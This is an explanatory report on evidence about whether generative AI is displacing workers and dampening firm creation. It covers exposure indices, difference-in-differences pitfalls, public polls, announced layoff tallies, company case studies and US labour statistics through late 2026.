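# Generative AI, job losses and business dynamism: what the evidence shows so far

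## What the two concerns are and how they can be tested

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or speech on request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and most research on its economic effects uses that month as the starting point. These systems can do many tasks that people are paid to do, such as drafting letters, answering customers, summarising contracts and writing programs. Many people fear that AI is taking jobs, or soon will. A second concern is that AI could mostly strengthen companies that are already large, leaving fewer people starting new ones and fewer jobs moving from declining businesses to growing ones.

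A concern has to be stated precisely before data can contradict it. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) reports a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise the unemployment rate to between 10 and 20 percent. That forecast can be tested because it specifies a group, a size and a deadline, unlike the general claim that "AI is killing jobs". The first concern can be tested as the claim that employment, in the whole economy or in some identifiable group, is lower than it would have been without generative AI. The second is that firm creation and job turnover are lower than they would have been. Both are hard to test, mainly because nobody can observe the economy without AI. Employment can grow while AI holds it back, and it can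 fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

Displacement here means work lost to AI, whether an employer dismisses someone, leaves a job unfilled or never creates it. The definition is this wide because layoff counts don't include jobs that were never filled or created.

### From tasks to jobs

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared. Yet Chicago Booth Review reports that demand for radiologists has risen, partly because the population has aged. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu explain such cases by describing most jobs as bundles of tasks that someone must perform together. Besides reading scans, a radiologist checks them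 against the patient's history, judges urgency and signs the report.

Time saved on a task can raise or lower employment. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard framework for this in 2018, and *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) applies it to developing economies. A displacement effect lowers the demand for labour as machines take over tasks. A productivity effect raises it as output becomes cheaper, customers buy more, and new tasks appear in which people still have the advantage.

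A small calculation gives a feel for how displacement and cheaper output trade off. Suppose a firm sells a service whose only cost is labour, pays a fixed wage and passes every saving on to its customers. Write *l* for the labour that one unit takes. The price then moves in proportion to *l*. Customers respond according to the elasticity of demand, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If that elasticity is constant, the quantity sold is proportional to *l*^(−*ε*). Employment is labour per unit times quantity, so it is proportional to

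*l* × *l*^(−*ε*) = *l*^(1 − *ε*).

Now let AI cut labour per unit by 20 percent, from 1 to 0.8.

| Elasticity of demand | Price | Output | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 1.25 |

The same technology, saving the same amount of labour, removes 11 percent of the jobs in one market and adds 25 percent in another. Where the elasticity of demand is exactly one, extra sales offset the saved labour and employment does not change.

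A 20 percent fall in labour corresponds to a 25 percent rise in output per hour, which is within the 15–30 percent range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for most experiments in real workplaces. But those experiments measure single tasks. If a task takes up two-fifths of the working day, a 20 percent saving on it reduces labour for the whole service by only 8 percent.

The result also depends on the assumption about prices. If labour makes up half the firm's costs, the same saving lowers the price by only 10 percent, and with an elasticity of 2 employment ends at 0.99 of its old level instead of 1.25. A firm that keeps the whole saving as profit sells no more than before and needs 20 percent fewer workers, whatever the elasticity.

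Automation has both added and cut jobs in the past, sometimes within one industry. *Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. Employment in these industries first grew along with productivity because demand was highly elastic. When cloth became cheaper, for example, people who had owned very little of it bought more. Later, demand became satiated and further automation cut jobs. Nobody yet knows what stage demand for software, legal advice or translation has reached.

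An elasticity above one may not be enough to prevent job losses. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labour market in which AI workers can themselves fill vacancies. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the calculation above predicts more jobs for people, unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. At 4 it rises by 0.7 points, and at 8 the rise is indistinguishable from zero. AI ends up doing about a third of the work whether the elasticity is low or high, but firms expand enough to keep their human staff as well only when it is high. In the low-elasticity runs, reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 of the 21.6 human jobs lost and layoffs for 8.6, which is a reason to look for displacement in hiring data. These results come from a model, and its "low" elasticity is low only relative to the other values tested.

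New tasks are the hardest channel to quantify in advance, because a list of today's occupations cannot include the ones that AI may create. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* notes that, according to census records, most current American employment is in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

### Measuring firm creation and job turnover

Business dynamism is the pace at which firms are born, grow, shrink and die, and at which jobs move between them. In the United States it had been declining for decades before ChatGPT. Two rates capture most of it:

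Entry rate = new firms in a year ÷ all firms

Job reallocation rate = (jobs created + jobs destroyed) ÷ average employment

Jobs created are those that new and expanding firms add during the period, and jobs destroyed are those that shrinking and closing firms lose. Average employment is the mean of the totals at the start and the end. A town with 1,000 firms, 90 of which opened this year, has an entry rate of 9 percent. If the town starts the year with 20,000 jobs, and some firms add 2,600 while others lose 2,400, it ends with 20,200. Its job reallocation rate is (2,600 + 2,400) ÷ 20,100, or about 25 percent, but net growth is only 1 percent because most of the gains and losses cancel out.

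New businesses can be counted at two stages. A business application is a US filing for an employer identification number, which may not lead to a working business. An employer startup is a new firm that has paid at least one employee. AI could easily make the two counts diverge, because someone who uses it to run a one-person consultancy may file an application and never hire anyone. A boom in applications is therefore weak evidence about jobs.

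A rise in the job reallocation rate is also ambiguous. When an established firm shrinks because AI does part of its work, job destruction rises, which raises the reallocation rate. But if a firm that would have expanded stays the same size, job creation falls and so does the rate. Displacement can therefore make an economy look more or less dynamic, and distinguishing the two cases requires separate figures for job creation and destruction.

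The concerns about jobs and about firms also depend on each other. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats the effect on total employment as the gains from new firms, industries and occupations minus the job losses inside existing firms. Suppose AI leads a region's existing firms to shed 300 workers while new firms, some of them possible only because of AI, hire 250. A study of the existing firms would find a loss of 300 jobs, but the regional total would fall by only 50. If AI also discouraged new firms from forming, so that they hired only 100 people, the total would fall by 200, even though existing firms still shed the same 300 workers. Even in the first case, people who lost their jobs could face hardship, because the new firms may hire others.

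### How researchers score exposure to AI

Few datasets record both which workers use AI and what happens to their jobs. Most studies therefore use occupation as a proxy, giving each occupation an exposure score that estimates how much of its work current AI could do or speed up. The score does not measure actual use.

The most influential scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). They are based on O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks, with 19,265 tasks in the version used. Human annotators and the language model GPT-4 judged whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. A task counts as directly exposed if a chatbot alone could do this, falls into a second class if additional software built on the model would be needed, and is otherwise unexposed.

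An occupation's score depends on how much credit the second class of tasks receives. A job with ten equally important tasks, two directly exposed and four exposed only with extra software, scores 0.2 if the four get no credit, 0.4 if they get half credit and 0.6 if they get full credit. Most later studies use half credit. On that version, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that around 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent in occupations with at least half. They did not predict adoption, and their score does not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one.

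The ratings are less reliable than these percentages suggest. On direct exposure, the annotators and GPT-4 agreed about 81 percent of the time, but both called only about one task in seven exposed, and raters labelling at random at those rates would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between the human and machine labels was 0.22. Agreement was considerably better when the half-credit scores were averaged over whole occupations.

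A different approach is to look at what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches anonymised Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks and sorts them into five types of interaction (Anthropic, 2026, *Learning curves*). Directive requests ("translate this document") and feedback loops count as automating use, in which AI does the task with little human input. Task iteration, validation and learning count as complementary use (Anthropic calls it augmentation), in which AI helps a person do the work.

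*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that automating use made up 41 percent of conversations on Anthropic's consumer site in January 2025. Automating use overtook complementary use by August, then fell back to 45 percent in November, when complementary use was 52 percent. Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software use it mostly for automation, so figures from the consumer site alone understate automation.

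At Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined estimates of what AI can do with data on how it is used. Their measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if it was rated feasible in 2023 and appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. Fully automated use gets full weight, and complementary use gets half weight. Observed exposure is far below the theoretical score. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in principle speed up 94 percent of tasks, but observed exposure was 33 percent. Authorising drug refills, for example, was rated fully exposed in 2023, but the researchers had not seen Claude do it.

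Exposure scores differ partly because researchers must choose how much credit to give tasks that need extra software, and no evidence can settle that choice. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) took the 2023 ratings and varied only this credit. The number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 was 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. They also built a new index using seven AI models that were given recent evidence about each task, and calibrated it to Claude usage. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. With a cutoff of 0.5, court reporters would no longer count as exposed, but paralegals still would.

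Scores based on usage have a further problem because the users of an AI platform are not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of US employment but 32 percent of consumer Claude conversations and 52 percent of enterprise ones. They ran the same employment regression several times, changing only the source of the chat logs. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9, and replacing consumer logs with enterprise logs reversed its sign. Reweighting the logs to match the workforce shrank the estimates by 42 to 93 percent. These results undermine any single headline estimate based on one company's logs.

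A single exposure score for each occupation also hides variation within the occupation. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scores individual job postings and finds that exposure differs between senior and junior jobs in the same occupation and changes over time.

Still, some findings hold when the exposure measure changes. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, at the think tank EIG (2025), repeated their labour-market analyses with five exposure measures and found similar results. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), nine AI raters all produced nearly the same rise in British workers' average exposure between 2017 and 2023–24. The rise came almost entirely from growth in exposed occupations. An employment result that holds across several measures, including ones built in different ways, deserves more trust than one that depends on a single measure.

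### Comparing groups before and after

Once researchers have a score, they usually run a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. The invented example below sets employment in both groups to 100 in 2022.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 103 | 100 | 95 |
| Less exposed occupations | 98 | 100 | 102 |

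After 2022 the exposed group loses 5 points and the other gains 2, so the difference-in-differences is −7. AI may not account for all of it, because in the two years before ChatGPT the exposed group had already lost 3 points while the other gained 2, a gap of −5. This earlier difference in the groups' paths is called a pre-trend. If it would have continued unchanged, it should be subtracted, which leaves only −2 points to attribute to AI. But if it reflected a temporary shock that would have faded, subtracting it is wrong.

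The same problem arises in real data. A 2026 Brookings review describes work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and fits the rise in interest rates better. Exposed occupations also differ from others in many ways besides AI, such as how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can work from home. In Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more on average than workers with no exposure.

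Massenkoff and McCrory followed unemployment in those two groups and found a change in the gap too small to distinguish from zero. Economists call this a null result, and the effects it can rule out depend on how precise the estimate is. Their analysis could detect a relative rise of roughly one percentage point, so it would have picked up a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3 to 6 percent, but it could have missed a rise much smaller than one point.

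Even when the groups followed parallel trends beforehand, the method can misstate job losses. It measures only the difference between the groups, so if AI raised unemployment equally in both, the estimate would be zero. It can also overstate the net loss when displaced office workers take jobs in less exposed occupations, because those moves raise employment in the comparison group.

### Older data, newer AI

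AI has changed faster than the statistics that might show its effects. When Eloundou and colleagues collected their ratings, public chatbots ran on GPT-3.5-generation models, and Mouchel and colleagues point out that employment studies published in 2026 still use those ratings. In their own updated instructions, Mouchel and colleagues ask raters to assume an agent, a system that plans, browses the web and works in office software through the worker's own accounts.

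Such systems moved into ordinary use within about a year. In mid-2025 most use of Claude was conversational. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in its Economic Index that sessions increasingly consisted of long-running tasks and that its models could work autonomously for hours. Blog posts illustrate this change. Someone writing one with Claude in a chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, typically goes through 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, contains a single human prompt. The shift went much further inside the company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. An AI developer is very different from a typical employer, and an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's,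 but the figure gives an idea of what is technically possible and of how hard it would have been to predict from a 2024 survey.

Most of the employment evidence predates these agents. The panel that Yin and Ogut analysed ends in 2024. EIG published in August 2025, and Massenkoff and McCrory in March 2026. Adoption was also limited, with fewer than one in five US firms using AI in any capacity, according to Census Bureau figures that Brookings cites. The effect on jobs depends on how many hours people use AI as well as on what it can do. A null result from this period is therefore evidence about chatbots in limited use, and only weak evidence about agents in wide use. If a study finds that AI was already destroying many jobs in early 2023, when the tools were weak and few firms had adopted them, the timing makes another cause more likely.

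## Opinion polls, layoff announcements and workers' own reports

Pollsters have asked the public how it expects AI to affect jobs and have asked workers what has already happened to them, and a consultancy records the reasons employers give for cutting staff. These answers are available sooner than most research, and the newest cover the months in which AI agents came into ordinary use. But they are opinions and explanations from people who may be mistaken or have something to gain.

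### What the public expects

Most Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs, and their share has grown quickly. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 randomly selected adults between 19 and 23 March 2026 and asked whether advances in AI would probably reduce "the number of job opportunities for people", raise it or leave it much the same. Seventy percent expected a decrease, 7 percent an increase and 18 percent little difference. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll of the same title, 56 percent expected a decrease and 13 percent an increase. The later poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain the 14-point rise in the share expecting a decrease.

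Other pollsters report similar majorities, although they ask different things. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 found 71 percent concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently (eWeek, *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss*). That question measures worry, and people can worry about something they think unlikely. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in late June 2026 what AI would do to jobs over the next 20 years, and a larger share than in 2024 expected fewer jobs. Those respondents may expect little change before the 2040s. Quinnipiac's question has no time limit, and none of the three questions covers how many jobs would be lost.

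People are much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs overall. Of the 800 employed adults in Quinnipiac's 2026 sample, 30 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier. Nearly half were not concerned at all. Similar shares of office and manual workers expected fewer jobs overall (71 and 73 percent), but only 41 percent of office workers were not at all concerned about their own jobs, compared with 60 percent of manual workers.

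The same split appears in the youngest group, adults born from 1997 onwards. They were the most pessimistic generation about the job market, with 81 percent expecting fewer opportunities. Yet only 26 percent of those with jobs were concerned about losing them to AI, slightly below the average for all workers. The subgroup is small, so the exact figure means little, but the pattern makes sense if young people mainly fear that they won't be hired, since those with jobs already have been.

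Small differences in whom a poll asks, and how, can produce very different results. The Center Square (2026), a news service, reported that about 70 percent of registered voters were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace them at work, more than twice Quinnipiac's 30 percent. Its pollster surveyed 2,585 voters in early June, ten weeks after Quinnipiac. Quinnipiac asked its question only of people with jobs, and its phrase "make obsolete" may sound less immediate than "replace". It is not clear that either difference explains the 40-point gap. Until someone asks both questions of the same people, it is safer to compare a pollster's results with its own earlier ones than with another pollster's.

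Worry also varies across the workforce. The Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, released an Ipsos survey in summer 2026 in which 12 percent of Black workers expected AI to replace their job, compared with 4 percent of white workers, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). Among unemployed respondents, 41 percent said AI had already had a negative effect on their field. This figure reflects opinions about a field, so it doesn't show how many of them lost their jobs to AI.

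These polls offer almost no evidence on the second concern, that AI will strengthen large companies and discourage new ones. Quinnipiac asked about jobs, schools, medicine, political advertising, military targeting and data centres, but not about small firms or starting a business. Its nearest question was whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Five percent said yes, 47 percent said no and 46 percent said they did not know enough to answer. These answers show distrust of the companies that build AI, but not whether people expect AI to help or hinder someone starting a business.

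### What workers say has happened to them

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent, whether or not workers used the technology at work.

Taken literally, that figure implies 32 million job losses in two years, or 1.3 million a month, since about 160 million Americans have jobs. Employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people for all reasons in September 2026, according to official figures in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). Unless AI losses replaced other layoffs, the monthly total would have to rise by about four-fifths. Some of the 20 percent probably comes from the question format, since people who have no idea of a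 probability often answer "fifty-fifty" and pull the average up.

Workers' own reports are far milder. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed adults between 30 July and 4 August 2026. The survey included three questions about the period since 2023: whether AI had cost respondents a job, for example by automating their tasks; whether they had landed a job that did not exist before AI; and whether they had received a promotion that they believed was related to AI (Dixon, 2026, *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*).

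| Since 2023, because of AI | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a job | about 3% | about 95% |
| Landed a new kind of job | about 6% | 90% |
| Received a promotion or advancement | about 9% | 88% |

On each question, another 3 to 4 percent were not sure, so about as many people were unsure whether they had lost a job as said they had. Three percent of 1,250 is fewer than 40 people. Even with a perfectly random sample, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way, and YouGov's respondents had chosen to join an online panel. At such low percentages, a few careless answers noticeably change the result.

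Subtracting the losses in the table from the gains also wouldn't give the net effect on employment. A promotion doesn't necessarily add a job, and a worker who lost one job to AI and then found another that AI had created would appear in both the first and second rows.

A larger problem is that YouGov interviewed only people who had jobs, so the survey misses anyone who lost work to AI and was still looking. The unemployment rate was 4.1 percent when the survey began. If every unemployed person had lost their last job to AI, which is implausible, the share of the labour force that had lost a job to AI would be 4.1 percent plus 3 percent of the remaining 95.9 percent, or about 7 percent. If AI was responsible for one unemployed person in ten, a more believable assumption, the share would be 3.3 percent. Omitting the unemployed therefore doesn't overturn Dixon's result, but this rough calculation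 leaves out people who gave up looking for work, and Dixon notes that the workforce was shrinking at the time.

No such correction is possible for jobs that employers never advertised. For example, an insurer with 200 claims handlers might normally lose 30 a year and replace them all. If it buys an AI system and then replaces only ten, it will have 180 handlers a year later. Nobody there has lost a job to AI, and the 20 people who would have been hired can't report the loss to a pollster because they don't know the vacancies would have existed. They may have found other work, or they may be part of the hiring slowdown among young workers, which can show up in payroll records but not in surveys of this kind.

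Workers can also be wrong about why jobs were cut. A manager may blame AI for closing a team when the cause was a lost contract, or the reverse. Dixon acknowledges that workers can rarely be certain whether AI is to blame.

Three percent of about 160 million workers is nearly five million people, more than twenty times the number of job cuts that American employers have publicly attributed to AI since 2023. The size of this gap suggests that the worker survey and the employer announcements measure different things.

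### How announced job cuts are counted

Most headlines about AI layoffs rely on a single source, the monthly tally by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that advises companies on dismissals and helps the dismissed workers find new jobs. The tally counts the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and reason. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

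CME Group (2026), a financial exchange operator that follows the Challenger report for traders, describes it as a count of corporate layoff announcements that draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, and advises caution in reading it. The tally covers only cuts that employers make public, most of which have not yet happened when Challenger counts them. Recruiting News Network's *Layoff announcements just hit the highest level since the pandemic* points out that it also includes multinational firms' job cuts abroad. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) stresses that the tally does not independently measure what caused the cuts, because employers give the reasons themselves.

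By this count, 2026 has been by far the biggest year for AI-related cuts. The totals for all causes come from Challenger's release of 3 December (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). The AI figures for November and the year so far come from a report on that release by the Chinese financial news site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), and are consistent with the 2025 totals that Challenger had already published.

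| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | about 1,300 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts rose from 5 to 21 percent because cuts attributed to AI increased by 160 percent while total announced cuts fell by 41 percent. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the AI share would have been 12 percent.

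Federal cutbacks made the total for 2025 unusually high. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of that year's cuts to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, and another 20,976 to the loss of federal funding that followed. Without those cuts, the AI share in 2025 would have been a little over 6 percent. The share has risen since then on any of these calculations, but "from 5 to 21 percent" overstates the increase.

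The monthly figures vary widely. Employers cited AI for 142 cuts in December 2025. AI's share of cuts was 7 percent in January 2026, 25 percent in March and 26 percent in April, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026), before the record of 40 percent in May. It then fell sharply, and employers attributed fewer than 9,000 cuts to AI from August to October combined. In November the number rose sixteenfold.

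A few very large announcements dominate Challenger's tally, so the change between August and November doesn't mean that AI became more useful. November may be an example. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said that month that it planned to use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Consumer products firms announced 16,807 cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly figure since at least 2012. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger's release doesn't include the number of cuts it counted for the company, but judging by these figures, one four-year plan seems to make up a large part of November's total.

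The kind of company citing AI did change in November. Earlier in the year, technology firms such as Block, Snap and Atlassian had cited it when announcing large cuts. In November, consumer goods makers and insurers did so too. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, singled this out as the new development. Insurance companies announced 5,711 cuts, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008. The insurer Allstate was among those planning to reduce staff as part of an AI efficiency programme. If companies outside technology keep citing AI, it will be harder to dismiss AI-related cuts as a result of the technology industry's hiring spree during the pandemic.

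Job cuts attributed to AI are small compared with ordinary layoffs. They averaged about 12,900 a month from January to November 2026. Official layoffs and discharges ran at about 1.6 million a month, and edged down to 1.567 million in October, as Carter (2026) reported in *Job Market*. AI-attributed cuts equalled about 0.8 percent of monthly layoffs, and only 2.4 percent in May, when they reached a record. The comparison is loose because Challenger counts planned cuts, some of them to jobs overseas, while the official survey counts dismissals that have taken place in the United States.

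Challenger's layoff announcements, for all reasons combined, equal only about 4 percent of layoffs in official statistics. Most dismissals happen without a press release, at firms too small to attract reporters or in numbers too small to require a public notice. If AI led a million small employers to let one person go each, very few of those losses would appear in Challenger's count. The count is useful for tracking how large companies talk about AI, and perhaps for spotting which industries to examine next, but it could be far too high or far too low as an estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

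### What happened after the announcements

A few well-known companies have made claims specific enough to follow up. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Most of Klarna's agents worked for outside contractors, so the assistant could take over this work without Klarna dismissing 700 of its own employees. Klarna's own workforce also shrank, from 5,527 employees at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to its share prospectus. By late 2025 the company reported fewer than 3,000. Like the imaginary insurer above, it reduced its workforce mainly by freezing recruitment and not replacing people who left.

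In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered and that it was recruiting human agents again. Its headcount kept falling afterwards, which doesn't support many commentators' conclusion that replacing people with AI had failed. The fall doesn't prove Klarna's original claim either, because the company had strong reasons to shrink with or without AI. It had already laid off about a tenth of its staff in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when investors turned against unprofitable financial technology firms, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

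Amazon gave two explanations for the same cuts within days. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff to expect AI to reduce the company's office workforce over the following years. In October Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts in a message calling AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later Jassy attributed the cuts to culture, telling investors that the company had added too many layers of management and that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet. Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026.

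Amazon's total headcount doesn't help in choosing between these accounts, because warehouse and delivery workers vastly outnumber its roughly 350,000 office staff. The company employed about 1.56 million people at the end of 2024 and slightly more a year later. Cutting 30,000 jobs would remove close to a tenth of the office workforce but about 2 percent of all employees.

Salesforce, which sells business software, was the most specific of the three. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in the late summer of 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce added that it had moved hundreds of those people to other departments. That leaves most of the roughly 4,000 unaccounted for, and some may have left without being replaced. Salesforce also sells these agents, so saying that they reduce its need for support staff helps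 promote its product.

In all three cases, many if not all of the jobs did disappear. Outsiders can't establish how many would have disappeared anyway, because companies seldom publish the necessary figures, such as the number of customer queries handled before and after, the quality of the answers and the spending on contractors. AI is a convincing explanation if a support department handles the same volume equally well with half the people and no extra contractors, but not if volume has also halved.

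### Do employers exaggerate or conceal the role of AI?

Executives have an incentive to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because reorganising around AI sounds like a plan for growth, while admitting to falling sales or overhiring is embarrassing. Critics call this AI-washing. The incentive is strongest at companies that sell AI, and technology firms account for 26 percent of all cuts announced so far in 2026, more than any other industry.

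Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that there was talk of AI replacing workers en masse but "we are not seeing that in the labor data". The magazine adds that a plan looks much like cost-cutting if the company cannot say which work it is redesigning. Klarna and Salesforce could at least name a department and a task, but many announcements mention only efficiency.

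In some AI-related layoffs, AI does none of the dismissed workers' tasks. A company that spends billions on data centres may cut its payroll to help pay for them. Its executives can truthfully say that the layoffs are connected with AI, and Challenger would have grounds to record them that way. But these cuts would happen even if the technology turned out not to work, and they should end when the building boom does, so they are weak evidence of how many workers AI can replace.

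Firms also have reasons to keep quiet about replacing workers with AI. Seventy percent of the public expect AI to reduce job opportunities, and 76 percent told Quinnipiac that businesses are not transparent enough about their use of it. An employer that admits to replacing people with software therefore invites bad publicity, and may also unsettle the staff it wants to keep. "Restructuring" is a safer explanation, and employers gave it for 133,611 job cuts in 2025, more than twice as many as they attributed to AI. If AI caused a quarter of the restructuring cuts, the AI total for the year would have been about 60 percent higher.

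The choice of label made an even bigger difference earlier in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that by the end of July, Challenger had recorded 10,375 cuts that employers explicitly attributed to AI and another 20,219 under "technological updates", a category that included automation and AI implementation. Adding the two together would have nearly tripled the AI count. A separate analysis cited by eWeek counted 76,440 jobs already cut in 2025 as employers turned to AI, well above the 54,836 that Challenger attributed to AI in the entire year. The definitions vary so much that the exact totals deserve little weight.

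Some companies may exaggerate AI's role in layoffs while others conceal it, and the two biases need not cancel out. A listed software company talking to investors has more to gain from citing AI than a hospital or a family-owned manufacturer talking to its local newspaper. Announcements would then overstate AI's role in the technology industry and understate it elsewhere, so the recent spread of such announcements to insurers and consumer goods makers could partly reflect a change in what executives are willing to say, as well as in what they do. Representative surveys of firms avoid part of this problem because they promise confidentiality and reach companies that have announced nothing.

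Governments could reduce the guesswork by requiring employers to disclose why they are cutting jobs, and New York was the first state to try. Large employers there must file a notice with the state before a mass layoff. Since March 2025 they have had to state on the form whether technological innovation or automation is a reason for the cuts and, if so, specify the technology. By early 2026, none of the companies that had filed notices, including Amazon, had answered yes.

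The empty box on the government form is hard to reconcile with employers' public statements, which attributed tens of thousands of cuts across the country to AI over much the same period. AI may seldom have been the direct cause, and executives may have been more careful on the form than in front of investors. Or companies may have feared the attention that ticking the box would bring, and easily convinced themselves that the real reason was a reorganisation in which AI played a part. A yes-or-no question about motive can't distinguish between these explanations.

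The form would not measure displacement even if every employer answered honestly, because it applies only to mass layoffs. An employer that shrinks by not replacing people who resign, as Klarna did, has no layoff to report.

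## National employment statistics and how large an effect they could miss

National statistics count people in work, so they register jobs that disappear without a layoff. They cover firms of every size and don't depend on anyone explaining why a job disappeared. But everything else in the economy affects them too.

### The US economy in late 2026

The US economy lost a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The unemployment rate still fell by 0.1 percentage points, to 4.0 percent, because the labour force (everyone working or looking for work) shrank by about 178,000. It has shrunk by a million over the past year.

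The unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. There were 6.9 million unemployed people in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which implies a labour force of about 172.5 million and a rate of about 4 percent. If the million people missing from the labour force were still looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6 percent. AI could therefore push people out of the labour force without raising the unemployment rate, but retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force.

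Economists drew opposite conclusions from the November figures. Carl Weinberg of the consultancy High Frequency Economics called them "awesomely strong", arguing that employers had stopped adding jobs because almost everyone who wanted one already had one. Employment could also be flat if AI were displacing workers, because employers would then want fewer people. Wages rose 3.0 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. That is odd if firms were competing for scarce workers, but it isn't evidence of AI displacement in particular.

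A single month's figure is also too noisy to support a firm conclusion. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that the same release cut the job gains for September and October by 78,000. September's gain went from 60,000 to 3,000, a revision more than nine times the size of November's loss. Rainey also credits heavy investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, so the national total combines any jobs lost to AI with jobs that investment in AI helped create.

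Productivity should rise if firms are producing as much with fewer people. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that output per hour grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI could have contributed to that growth, but so could new machinery or the closure of inefficient firms. Productivity can also rise without job losses if workers produce more.

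Labour's share of national income has fallen to a record low. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 may become the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share would be expected to fall if software were replacing paid work, but it can also fall without job losses. Suppose a company dismisses nobody, and its income rises from $100 million to $110 million while its wage bill rises from $50 million to $54 million. Labour's share falls from 50 to 49 percent even though the company is paying its staff more. Very high profits at a few technology companies could lower the national share in the same way.

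### The Yale Budget Lab's tracker

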